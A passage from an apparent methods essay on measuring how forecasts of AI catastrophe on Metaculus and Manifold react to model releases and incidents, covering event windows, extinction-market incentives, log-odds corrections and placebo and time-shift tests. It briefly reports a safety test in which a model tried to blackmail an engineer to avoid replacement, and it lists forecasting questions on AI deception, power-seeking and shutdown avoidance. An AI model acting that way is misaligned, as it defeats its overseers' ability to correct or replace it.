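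The Center then asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, because an early leak could have spoiled its press plans. He sold his shares and asked Manifold on 23 May whether it would remove the market. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information, and it didn't know which organisation was asking. Quinesweeper took the market off the public listings, hid some of the comments and changed his username, which made people more curious.

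Around the same time, a user called Hyperion saw the statement, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two others. All three bet heavily on YES. They and other users then filled the comments with jokes, and some traders concluded that the whole thing was a meme. Several insiders also agreed not to push the price above 55%, so they could keep buying cheaply. Jack, one of the site's best forecasters, was 95% sure somebody had inside information but was unsure about the timing. The day before the statement came out, he put the chance of publication in May at 55%. He bet on NO because it was easier to fill large orders on that side, and lost a sizeable sum.

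On the morning of 30 May, Katja Grace, a researcher who had signed the statement, kept refreshing the page until it went public. Her bet at 10:06 moved the price from 59% to 92%. The Center announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

An event study whose window opened that morning would have started with the statement's probability already at 59%. By the event-study formula, only 41% of the statement's effect would have been left to observe, at least among people who had followed the market. The market covered only whether a statement would appear, so the signatories could still come as a surprise. A window opening on 19 May would have started when most people had no reason to expect a statement. The insiders' agreement is also a warning, because some traders may already know the answer even when the price stays near 50%.

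For releases, a window that opens 15 trading days (about three weeks) beforehand seems reasonable. It would cover METR's week of early access to GPT-4.5, though not the months that some testers had with GPT-4. The bond studies support a similar length. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and Björkegren looked back 30 days and found little movement before the last 15. An accident can't leak before it happens, so its window can open the day before. If a developer discovers an incident and discloses it later, the window needs to open three weeks before the disclosure, as it does for a release.

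### Events that arrived together

Several of the most important releases came within days of an incident or a public warning, and the amount of separation varies.

Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025. Its safety report, published the same day, described a test in which the model worked at a fictional company and tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. No event window can separate any effect of the release from any effect of the report. Many outside tests have the same problem. In METR's *Evaluation reports*, the entries for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 all carry the model's release date. Reports published later are more useful, but they can still fall close to another release. METR published its report on Claude 3.7 on 4 April 2025, more than five weeks after the model's release, and Meta released Llama 4 the next day.

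xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on 8 July 2025, and the company launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July. Manifold's record of individual trades could in principle separate reactions to the two events, but a daily Metaculus figure barely could. The order helps a little, since a shift in forecasts on 8 July can't be a reaction to seeing Grok 4 in use. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, and Anthropic published its espionage report the next day. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro followed on 17 and 18 November, so a shift that week has at least four possible causes.

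OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems is dated 22 March, and most of the press coverage began on 28 and 29 March. A window that closes five trading days after the release ends on 21 March and excludes the letter, but one that closes after 15 trading days includes it. Excluding the letter is debatable because it was largely a reaction to GPT-4, so if it changed forecasts, the change was arguably a delayed effect of the release.

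The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk belong on a separate list of public warnings, since they are neither releases nor incidents, and a researcher can then mark any window that contains one. It is also best to decide beforehand how to treat releases that fall close to incidents, for example by reporting the results with and without every release that has an incident within five trading days. Dropping these releases altogether would exclude some of the most important events of the period.

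### The crowding of 2025 and the length of the window

Of the 30 release dates, six are in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025. In 2025, 241 of the 250 US trading days (96%) were within 15 trading days of a release, compared with 56% in 2023 and 60% in 2024. The nine exceptions in 2025 were 2, 3 and 6 January, 29 August, 2 to 5 September, and 21 October. If releases by Meta and DeepSeek are added, the only exception is 21 October. Metaculus and Manifold are also open at weekends, but the 2025 share is still 93% if all calendar days are counted, with a window of three weeks on each side of a release.

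Nearly every day in 2025 was within three weeks of a release, so even if every jump in a forecast that year fell that close to one, this would be almost no evidence that releases caused the jumps. The other nine days, more than half of them around one US holiday, cannot show how forecasts behave when nothing is happening. The problem is just as bad for incidents, because almost every incident in 2025 has a release in its window.

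Shorter windows help because they leave some days away from any release. Only 124 of the 250 days, about half, were within five trading days of a release, while all were within 30. A short window also picks up less unrelated movement. If daily changes are independent, the noise in their total grows with the square root of the number of days, so a window of 15 days on each side has about 1.7 times the noise of one with five, and a window of 30 has about 2.4 times. But a short window misses early leaks and late reactions.

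For bonds, a window of 15 days on each side of a release worked best. In the first version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi estimated that chance alone would produce a movement in 10-year bonds at least as large as the one around the releases 12% of the time with five days on each side and 3% of the time with 15. In the later version, which also corrected for testing many bonds at once, they estimated 4% with 15 days and 13% with 30. Metaculus forecasters have less reason to hurry than bond traders, so they may take longer to react to a release.

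For 2023 and 2024, 15 trading days on each side of an event is a good default, with five as a check. In 2025, the longer windows overlap so much that a regression has to divide the movement among several releases. Another approach is to test whether more surprising releases came with larger shifts, which requires no quiet days.

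## How large a shift to expect

If the forecast of an AI catastrophe moves by less than a percentage point in the weeks around a major release, forecasters may have ignored the release, or they may have reacted fully to news that warranted only a small change. A finding of "no movement" therefore means little until the researcher states how large a shift a real reaction would produce. The researcher also needs that number to judge whether the study has enough statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a shift that really happened.

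The expected shift has two parts:

expected shift = change in belief × pass-through

The change in belief is how far the event should move participants' own opinions, in log-odds. The pass-through is the share of that change that reaches the published figure. If a release should change beliefs by 0.2 and the pass-through is one half, the published figure moves by 0.1, for example from 10% to 10.9%.

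### From the pace of progress to the risk

By Bayes' theorem, the change in the log odds of a catastrophe after a release is the logarithm of the release's likelihood ratio. Hardly anyone has an opinion about that ratio, but a researcher can estimate it from people's opinions about whether the release is a sign of fast progress and how dangerous fast progress would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked about the risk of AI catastrophe in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which is close to the threshold in the Ragnarök questions. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI can by then match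 or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

Let q be the probability of rapid progress, and assume that slow progress is the only alternative. Then

P(catastrophe) = q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%

If a release raises q from 30% to 40%, the forecast rises from 4.4% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%) to 5.2% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%). That is a shift of 0.8 percentage points, or 0.18 in log-odds.

This would be an impressive release. It raises the odds of rapid progress from 3:7 to 4:6, so it must be 1.56 times as probable if progress is rapid as if it is slow, and a forecast of rapid progress should rise by 0.44 in log-odds. The catastrophe forecast rises by less than half as much, because catastrophe is unlikely even if progress is rapid and still possible, though less likely, if it is slow. Even a release that made rapid progress certain would raise the catastrophe forecast only to 10%, an increase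 of 0.88 in log-odds.

With a deadline of 2030, the experts' two figures are 0.08% and 1%. The same release would raise the forecast from 0.36% to 0.45%, a change of 0.23 in log-odds but less than 0.1 percentage points.

The starting level makes less difference. The Ragnarök questions implied a 13.2% chance of an AI catastrophe in early 2025. Suppose their forecasters also gave rapid progress a 30% chance and thought it five times as dangerous as slow progress. They would then put the chance of catastrophe at 30% under rapid progress and 6% under slow progress. If the release raised the chance of rapid progress to 40%, their overall forecast would rise to 15.6%, an increase of 0.20 in log-odds.

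The example is simplified. Progress could fall between the two scenarios. The median answers for slow and rapid progress may come from different experts, so perhaps no one expert gave both. A release can also change the risk within a scenario, for instance if the new model is unusually easy or hard to control. The experts answered in mid-2026, after seeing every release of 2023–2025, and they may not resemble the hobbyists who forecast during those years. The jump from 30% to 40% is also invented, and a routine release might raise q by only one percentage point, which would move the catastrophe forecast by only 0.02 in log-odds.

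Routine releases can't do much more than that, because people expect them. By the rules of probability,

P(catastrophe | event) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(event)

If forecasters were already 90% sure that a model this good would arrive by the month it did, its arrival can multiply their probability of catastrophe by at most 1.11. The same limit applies to incidents. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, so learning that one will happen by then can multiply the probability of catastrophe by at most 1.6. An event by 2031 would be more surprising. The experts' answers imply only about a 15% chance of one, so it could multiply the probability of catastrophe by up to about 6.

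Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) allows a similar calculation with dates instead of speeds. In November 2025, the forecast risk was 50% if AGI arrived in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. A release that moved 10 points of probability from the 2030s to the late 2020s should add 2.2 points to the overall risk (0.10 × 22). If the 10 points came from 2060–2099 instead, it should add 3.5. A forecaster who initially put 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% on the four periods would start with an overall risk of 31%, and the two increases would be 0.10 and 0.16 in log-odds.

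These results are close to the 0.18 from the expert survey, although the starting risk here is seven times as high. The size of the expected reaction changed during 2025, because the gap between the forecasts for the earliest and latest arrival shrank from 42 points to 35. We also don't know how carefully anyone maintains these figures, since the question doesn't resolve until 2125.

### Which events would change forecasters' minds

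A more direct approach is to ask forecasters how they would react to particular events. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions, about what would change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. It turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters and eleven experts then gave detailed forecasts on a shortlist. It defined extinction as a population below 5,000, as does lbiii's Metaculus question. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%, so the Metaculus figure of 2% lies between the two averages.

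For each event, participants gave the probability that it would happen and their probability of extinction if it did. An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would also change the forecast a lot. In symbols, its value of information is

V = P(event) × D₁ + P(no event) × D₀

where D₁ and D₀ measure how far the forecast would move in each case. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a forecast that moves from p to r, it is

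D = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

McCaslin and colleagues divided V by its maximum, the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that learning the event's outcome should remove on average.

One superforecaster's score of 25% supplied about 3.1 points of the 3.55% average for all eight superforecasters. This person gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections, the internet or housing by 2030, and would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. These answers give a V of about 0.0020, which is 25% of the maximum of 0.0079.

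The table gives the average scores for some of the events and the rough shift in log-odds if each event happened. The shifts come from multiplying each group's average probability of extinction by the average factor by which its members would change their own probabilities.

| Event | Superforecasters' score | Superforecasters' shift | Experts' score | Experts' shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does little, by 2050 | 6.34% | +3.2 | not asked | not asked |
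| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting or housing, by 2030 | 3.55% | +2.6 | 1.26% | +0.8 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that was seeking power, by 2050 | 1.59% | +0.9 | 3.00% | +0.4 |
| A leading AI is found to have deceived people, after a costly incident, by 2030 | 0.98% | +1.2 | 0.85% | +0.1 |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test, by 2030 | 0.27% | +0.1 | 0.15% | −0.3 |
| AI matches human intelligence, by 2040 | 0.14% | 0 | 4.19% | +0.4 |
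| No AGI that is also aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | −0.2 | 14.71% | +0.5 |

The superforecasters gave their highest scores mostly to questions about concrete harm, while the experts gave theirs to the lack of an aligned AGI, meaning one that reliably does what people want. The superforecasters also rated ten questions that were already popular on forecasting sites, such as those on the Turing test and human-level intelligence, and none scored above 0.28%. Nine of the thirteen questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten. If Metaculus forecasters think like these superforecasters, the researcher should expect a reaction close to zero to most capability news and a flat extinction forecast after a release.

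If forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold think like the experts, capability news should move their forecasts more, and some incidents less, than if they think like the superforecasters. For example, a costly case of deception would roughly triple the superforecasters' probability but raise the experts' by about a tenth. The experts thought such a case 66% likely by 2030, so one would not surprise them much. The same incident could therefore produce a large shift or almost none, depending on who forecasts on the question.

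The samples are too small for the ranking to be very reliable. Four to six experts answered each question, and no difference between the average scores within either group was statistically significant. People may also misjudge how they would react. Seven of the superforecasters gave new estimates in early 2024, some months after the main survey. One had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five hadn't changed. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two had responded to events or to thinking through scenarios.

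### Reactions that lower the forecast

A release can also make people less worried. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

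The fall from 25% to 20% is 0.29 in log-odds, more than the 0.18 rise in the example of an impressive release. GPT-4 can't account for all of the fall, since the other three had different reasons. But the case shows that a reaction to the public response can be late and at least as large as a reaction to the technology. A 15-trading-day window after GPT-4's release closed on 4 April 2023, when the project had barely begun.

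The two reactions could cancel out. In the earlier example, the release raises the forecast from 4.4% to 5.2%. If the attention that follows also leads forecasters to cut their risk estimates by 15% in both scenarios, the forecast drops back to 4.4%, and the line would be flat even though forecasters had changed their minds twice.

Incidents have the same ambiguity. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill 10% of humanity. The top-scoring event in *Conditional Trees* excludes this possibility because it requires both a million deaths and an expert judgement that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk. A million deaths followed by strict regulation could alarm the same superforecasters much less.

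The absence of news should move forecasts too. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. If none did by then, the worried group would become less worried, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Progress in many other capabilities didn't seem to matter much to either group.

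Rosenberg and colleagues illustrated how informative their better questions were with a worried person who starts at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's forecast drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. In log-odds, that is a fall of 1.6 or a rise of 0.24. The rise may come in many small steps as the deadline approaches, in which case a study that looks only at days with events would miss most of it.

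A study should therefore test whether releases raise the forecast, measure the absolute size of the shifts, and state in advance which releases should have raised the forecast and which should have lowered it.

### Bets that pay only if humanity survives

On Manifold, a change in belief affects the price only if someone trades on it, and people who become more worried about extinction have little reason to trade. A YES share would pay 1 mana if humanity died out, when nobody could spend it. Someone who thinks extinction is 30% likely would normally buy YES at 5%, but holding the shares to the end loses the stake in every future in which that person is alive. NO shares win in all of those futures, however likely the holder thinks extinction is.

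If traders in extinction markets were patient and cared only about mana they could use, they would push the price to zero and leave it there. *scrooge mcduck's shortform* argues that extinction prices instead behave like opinion polls. A comment under Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls such markets "mana-weighted polls", since traders with more mana have more influence on the price.

Scrooge McDuck's markets on smaller death tolls have much less of this problem, because most YES holders would survive to collect their winnings. The pass-through should therefore be higher for them than for extinction markets. A researcher who finds a reaction only in the markets on smaller death tolls can't conclude that forecasters saw no connection to extinction.

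Bryan Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* explains that a pessimist can gain from betting on the end of the world if the optimist pays first, because the pessimist can spend the money in the meantime. Caplan, an economist, made such a bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. Caplan pays $100 at once and receives $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030 (Econlib, 2017). His return if the world survives is about 5.5% a year, so the terms depend on how both men value money over time as well as on their views about AI. A private bet has no running price, so it can't be used in an event study.

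### Slow returns and loans

The price of YES in an extinction market stays above zero because betting on NO earns a low annual return. Suppose a NO share costs 0.95 mana and pays 1 mana in five years. The profit is 5.3% (0.05 / 0.95), or about 1% a year. A trader who can make 5% a year elsewhere would pay at most 0.78 mana (1 / 1.05⁵) for the share, even if certain of winning, and so has no reason to bet against a YES price below 22%. With a deadline 75 years away, even a trader who wants only 1% a year has no reason to bet against a price below 53%.

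If news should move the forecast from 4% to 6%, that shift is well inside these limits, so patient bettors don't have to correct the price afterwards. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains that, in general, traders leave prices too high when the true probability is below 50% and too low when it is above, because they value later payments less. It also examines Manifold's remedy, lending traders part of their stake while they wait.

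An older Manifold FAQ describes a free daily loan of 2% of a trader's remaining stake, which traders repay when the market resolves or they sell their shares. Manifold offered the loans so that people would bet on questions that take months or years to resolve. The rate was later 1%, at which a trader has borrowed back half the stake after 69 days and 97% within a year.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* concludes that loans barely help, but its example combines a very short bet with a very impatient trader. The trader makes a fair bet of 100 mana on a coin flip that pays out in a week, and values mana 1% less for each day of delay. The bet is worth −6.8 mana without loans and −6.6 with them. Loans matter much more for the five-year NO share and a trader who wants 5% a year. Without loans, 95 mana spent on NO is worth about 17 mana less than it cost. With a 1% daily loan, it is worth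 about 3 mana more than it cost, and the trader would bet against any YES price above 2%.

Limits on the loans weaken this considerably. Under Manifold's rules from 2026, free loans can't exceed the value of a trader's holdings after debts, and loans on any one market are capped at 5% of that value. Markets with ten or fewer traders don't qualify. In a comment on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one trader who had reached the limit complained of having no mana to invest in a three-year market with a return of over 5%. When free loans were temporarily unavailable, the same trader had raised the minimum profit they required for a new bet from 1.8% to 4%. Another warned that a cap on total loans pushes people towards short-term markets.

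Manifold also tried paying 5% annual interest on positions in January 2026, but soon stopped, partly because users created fake markets to collect the interest. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) points out that interest wouldn't have solved the problem, since a good trader would still give up the profits from other bets.

Cheaper loans make NO more attractive in an extinction market, where traders can collect only if NO wins, so they don't necessarily make the price more accurate. A change in the loan rules could move the price, or make it more or less responsive, without any news about AI. A researcher should record the dates of such changes along with those of rule clarifications.

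### A market that cancels itself

Yudkowsky designed his 2030 extinction market to avoid uncollectable winnings. It resolves to "N/A" in 2027 and never pays out on extinction. On Manifold, "N/A" means that everyone gets their stake back and loses any profit they made by selling shares. Until the market resolves, gains and losses count towards a trader's wealth.

Suppose a trader spends 100 mana on YES at 10% and sells for 150 when the price reaches 15%. The trader can use the extra 50 mana for other bets until 2027, when Manifold takes it back. So the reward for predicting the price correctly is an interest-free loan, worth about 5 mana if the trader can earn 5% a year on it for two years. This incentive is weak, but it applies equally to YES and NO bets and doesn't depend on the trader surviving a catastrophe.

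The incentive also fades as 2027 approaches, because a trader has less time to use the profit. The price might therefore react less to a release in late 2025 than to an equally surprising one in 2023. The price could also move more than beliefs do if traders expect a rush to buy YES after a frightening story. Under Manifold's more recent rules, only moderators and staff can resolve a market N/A, and creators are told not to count on it, so traders may wonder whether the refund will happen as planned.

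This market is at 13% and Martin Randall's version is at 5%, a gap of 1.04 in log-odds. That is almost six times the shift in the example of an impressive release. The different incentives may explain part of the gap, and Yudkowsky's market may also attract people who share his views.

### Scores that arrive in 2100

Metaculus forecasters don't stake any money, so slow returns aren't a problem, but extinction still distorts their incentives. One user joked that the best strategy on extinction by 2100 is to enter the lowest possible probability, because the forecaster gets the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score if it doesn't.

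Forecasters on Metaculus can score higher by understating the risk of extinction, as long as humanity survives. The site's logarithmic score gives about 100 points for near-certainty in the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. If humanity survives, someone who believes the risk is 5% and enters that figure throughout gets 92.6 points. Entering 0.1% throughout would earn 99.9, about 7 points more.

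Other forecasters replied that nobody should care about 7 points in 2100. One of them put the chance that Metaculus will still exist then at 6%, the chance that a given user will be alive at 1%, and the chance that a surviving user will still care at 15%, for a combined chance of about one in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate, or to be honest in public, should outweigh such a small incentive. Someone speaking for Metaculus said in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the site encourages people to enter their true beliefs on such questions. The temptation to forecast for points is greater when an extinction question has a deadline of 2030, because the points would arrive soon enough to matter to the forecaster.

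If points awarded in 2100 are too remote to tempt anyone to lie, they are also too remote to motivate anyone to log in after a release and change 4% to 5%. Forecasters who do so are acting out of interest or conscience. Many others probably leave an old number in place, which is a problem for an event study because it lowers the pass-through.

Nobody seems to have measured the pass-through on either site, so a researcher has to assume a range. If it is between a quarter and one, the impressive release that should change beliefs by 0.18 would move the published forecast by 0.05 to 0.18, from 4.4% to between 4.6% and 5.2%. For comparison, the two copies of Metaculus' 100-death question with the same date and almost the same number of forecasters differed by 0.29.

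## Measuring a shift and testing it against chance

A published forecast should move by only 0.05 to 0.18 in log-odds after an impressive release, and it may move that much in weeks with no AI news. To detect such a small shift, a researcher has to subtract the change expected without the release and then check whether the rest is larger than chance would produce.

Economists have done something similar with share prices since at least 1933. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes an early study in which James Dolley examined 95 stock splits and found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. Economists later also subtracted the return that the share would normally have earned, and called the remainder the abnormal return. In his own example of 600 earnings announcements, MacKinlay estimates each share's normal return from the 250 trading days before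 the event window. Kothari and Warner report in *Econometrics of Event Studies* that economists have published more than 500 event studies, and that the methods are quite reliable for short windows but still have serious limitations for long ones.

For a forecast, the equivalent is the abnormal shift:

abnormal shift = observed change in log-odds − change expected without the event

### Converting to log-odds

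The first step is to replace each daily probability with its log-odds, so that 4.4% becomes −3.08 and 5.2% becomes −2.90.

Converting a good forecast to log-odds makes it shift on average when news arrives, even though its probability does not, as a comment under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* shows. If a forecaster at 20% has a one in three chance of going to 40% and a two in three chance of going to 10%, the average probability stays at 20%, but the average log-odds fall from −1.39 to −1.60.

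For small movements, the expected fall is roughly (½ − p) times the variance of the change in log-odds. If a 4.4% forecast typically moves by 0.4 in log-odds over a window, and all of that movement reflects real news, its log-odds should fall by 0.07 on average. That is over a third of the shift from an impressive release. The fall also occurs around dates without events, so comparing event dates with those dates removes most of it. Some will remain if releases bring more news than ordinary days do, so the main analysis is worth repeating in plain probabilities.

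### Removing deadline decay

Suppose the risk of a disaster is λ per month for as long as it hasn't happened, and T months remain until the deadline. Divide the T months into n short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval safely is about 1 − λT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT). The probability of a disaster before the deadline is therefore

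p = 1 − exp(−λT)

A forecast of 10% with twelve months left implies a monthly hazard rate of λ = −ln(0.9)/12, or about 0.0088. After one uneventful month, the forecast should be 1 − exp(−0.0088 × 11) = 9.2%, which is 0.09 lower in log-odds. If it is still 10%, the chart shows a flat line, but the forecast has risen by 0.09 relative to its expected path, half the effect of an impressive release.

When the probability is small, the log-odds fall by about ln(time left before / time left after). Over a six-week window, the drop is less than 0.002 for a question with a deadline of 2100, but about 0.6 for a question with three months left. The correction is therefore negligible for the Ragnarök questions but large for the cyberattack questions that expired at the end of 2024. The question on extinction within five years of AGI needs no correction yet, because the five-year period hasn't begun.

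Correcting for decay changes the measured shifts in Manifold's billion-dollar market. Between the July and October 2025 copies of its page, the price for a disaster by the end of 2026 fell from 34% to 25%, a drop of 0.44 in log-odds. If the copies date from the middle of each month, decay alone should have lowered the price to 29%, about half of the drop. On the same assumption, decay should have lowered the price for a disaster by the end of 2029 from 55% to 53%. It rose to 62% instead, so the abnormal shift is 0.37 in log-odds rather than the 0.29 on the chart.

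The formula assumes a constant risk, which many people who worry about AI would reject. If the risk starts at zero and grows steadily over five years, one uneventful year should lower a 10% forecast only to 9.6%, compared with 8.1% under constant risk. The billion-dollar market has a price for each year, so we can estimate how traders expected the risk to change over time. In July 2025, their prices implied a risk of about 3% a month for the rest of that year and 2% a month in 2026. At those rates, the end-2026 price should have fallen to 28%, rather than the 29% expected under constant risk. Most questions have only one deadline, so a researcher should try both a constant and a rising risk.

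Readers can mistake deadline decay for an error. The blogger Scott Alexander was suspicious of a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* replied with the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The chance of rolling at least one zero starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, the chance falls every day, to 41% after five rolls and 10% after nine.

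The opposite problem is more likely on a neglected question. If nobody updates their forecast, the published figure stays at 10%, and the correction makes it appear to rise steadily. But this rise affects every date alike, so comparing event dates with ordinary dates should mostly remove it.

### Separating events whose windows overlap

The simplest estimate of the effect of releases is the average abnormal shift over all their windows. But this counts some days several times when windows overlap, as most do in 2025. A regression, which finds the set of effects that best fits the daily changes, can divide the movement among nearby events. Andrews and Farboodi used one for bond yields. With an added term for the usual daily drift, it becomes

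Δxₜ = μ + Σ_τ Σⱼ αⱼ · 1{t = τ + j} + εₜ

Here Δxₜ is the change in log-odds on day t after the correction for decay, and μ is the usual drift. The τ are the release dates, and j runs from, say, −15 to +15. The indicator 1{t = τ + j} equals 1 if day t comes j days after release τ and 0 otherwise, so αⱼ is the typical effect of a release j days after it, or before it if j is negative. The error εₜ is the part of the change that drift and releases don't account for.

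For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The change on 8 August is μ + α₃ + α₁ + ε, plus the terms for any other release in range. The sum of all the α's is the total effect of a typical release.

The regression assumes that every release has the same effect on the same schedule, and that the effects of nearby releases add up. Suppose release A raises the forecast by 0.3 on the day it comes out, release B comes out the next day and has no effect, and the model allows an effect on the day of release and the day after. The forecast changes by 0.3, 0 and 0 over the three days. The best fit is a rise of 0.2 on the day of a release and a fall of 0.1 the day after, although the forecast never fell. The estimated total effect per release is 0.1, but the true average is 0.15. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this weakness but consider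 an imperfect solution better than ignoring the overlap.

To test whether forecasters learn from incidents or releases, the researcher can add a second set of terms for incidents, so that the regression estimates the effect of each kind of event while controlling for the other. This works only if enough incidents occurred some time before or after a release, and few did in 2025. Thirty-one daily effects for each kind of event are also a lot to estimate from three years of data, so one effect per week would be more realistic.

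It is better to read the total at the end of the window than on the day of the event, because forecasts can take time to adjust. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) found that prices in live betting on basketball games on Kalshi moved quickly and in the right direction, but not far enough, even though traders had real money at stake and could see every basket. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for similar delays in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. On the questions with the most forecasts, a rise one day made a further rise the next day slightly more likely, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, and the effect was gone within two days. On questions with fewer forecasts, a rise was more often followed by a fall, probably because much of the movement was noise.

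Treating all releases as equally surprising also introduces error, usually by making the estimated effect too small. For example, a study by Santa-Clara and Valkanov of US presidential elections from 1928 to 1996 assumed that each party had a 50% chance every time. On that assumption, a Republican victory appeared to raise share prices by 1.3%, with a standard error of 0.9. When Snowberg and colleagues used odds from historical betting markets instead, the estimated effect was 3.0%, with a standard error of 1.2.

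For AI releases, the nearest substitute for betting odds is a forecasting question about AI capabilities. A researcher can regress the change in the catastrophe forecast on the change in the expected date of general AI, using every week in the period rather than a list of events. This automatically gives surprising releases more weight. But some people forecast on both questions, and the two forecasts could move together because those people may update both in the same visit.

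### The placebo-date test

Suppose the regression finds that releases raise the forecast by 0.1. The placebo-date test measures how often the same calculation would produce such a result on dates that have nothing to do with releases:

1. Estimate the total effect using the real release dates.
2. Draw random dates, as many in each year as there were releases.
3. Run the same regression with the random dates and record the total effect.
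4. Repeat this 5,000 times.
5. Count how many of the placebo effects are larger than the real one.

If 100 of the 5,000 are larger, the one-sided p-value is (100 + 1)/(5,000 + 1), or about 2%. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real dates. The researcher would have been just as interested in a large fall, so the test should be two-sided, and doubling the result gives a p-value of about 4%.

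Drawing the comparison dates within each year matters because more than half of the releases came in 2025. If the forecast rose throughout 2025 for some other reason, the release dates would capture more of that rise than dates drawn evenly from all three years, and the rise would look like an effect of the releases.

The test assumes that, within a year, the release dates are as good as random. This isn't quite true. Companies may hurry out a model in response to a rival's, and three of the releases in 2025 came on 12, 17 and 18 November. One unrelated jump that week would fall in the windows of all three. Random dates bunch together less often, so the placebo effects may vary too little and make the real effect look more significant than it is. The random dates should also exclude weekends, when companies rarely release models. (Fridays are less of a concern. Only two of the 30 releases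 came on one, but Andrews and Farboodi found that chance could easily explain the uneven spread over the working week.)

The closely spaced releases of 2025 cause the opposite error, making a true effect harder to distinguish from chance. Nearly every random date that year is within 15 trading days of a real release, so the placebo effects contain some of the real effect.

### The time-shift test

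The time-shift test leaves the release dates where they are and moves the whole forecast history instead. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, and Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, developed it independently. The researcher slides the history one day later, so that each release lines up with the wrong day, and estimates the effect again. The same is done for two days, three days and so on up to R days, in both directions. If B is the number of positions, including the original one, with an effect at least as large as the original effect, the one-sided p-value is

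p = B / (R + 1)

Dividing B by 2R + 1, the total number of positions, can make the p-value too small by a factor of almost two, because neighbouring positions give nearly the same result and don't count as separate trials.

The reason for using R + 1 is easiest to see when B = 1, where the original position has the largest effect. A position is a peak if its effect is larger than every other within R days on either side. Two peaks can't be within R days of each other, since each would need a larger effect than the other, so any stretch of R + 1 days contains at most one peak. If the forecast is unrelated to the releases, the original position is no more likely to be a peak than any other, so its chance is at most 1/(R + 1). A one-sided p-value of 5% thus requires shifts of at least 19 days each way, and a two-sided one requires at least 39.

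Yuan and Shou explain that shuffling the daily readings at random destroys the connection between one day and the next, which makes chance patterns look rarer than they are. Moving the end of the series to the beginning is also risky, since it would put December 2025 right before January 2023. The time-shift test avoids both problems by cutting off the ends.

Harris tried the time-shift test on simulated pairs of series that each tended to stay in one state for a while. A standard test that ignored this persistence usually found a connection between unrelated series. The time-shift test found one in 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs, and it detected the real connection in 869 of 1,000 related pairs.

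The time-shift test makes no assumption about how companies choose their release dates, so it doesn't matter if they copy each other. It does assume that the forecast's daily changes behave the same way throughout the period (stationarity). Questions often violate this in their first few weeks and again as the deadline approaches. For example, in the game with the ten-sided die, the first safe roll lowers the log-odds by 0.17 and the ninth by 0.75. The test could also mislead if forecasts became more volatile in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the growing number of releases.

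The time-shift test needs data from well before the first event and well after the last. Andrews and Farboodi shifted their bond data by up to 199 trading days and had to drop every release after 7 July 2025. A forecasting question has no data after it closes. Losing data weakens the test, so a result that passes the placebo test and narrowly fails the time-shift test may still be real. Andrews and Farboodi's main result for bonds had a p-value of 4% on the placebo test and 8% on the time-shift test.

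### Testing many questions at once

A researcher who tests ten questions for the effects of releases and incidents over two window lengths gets 40 results. At a 5% significance threshold, an average of two would be false positives if no event had any effect.

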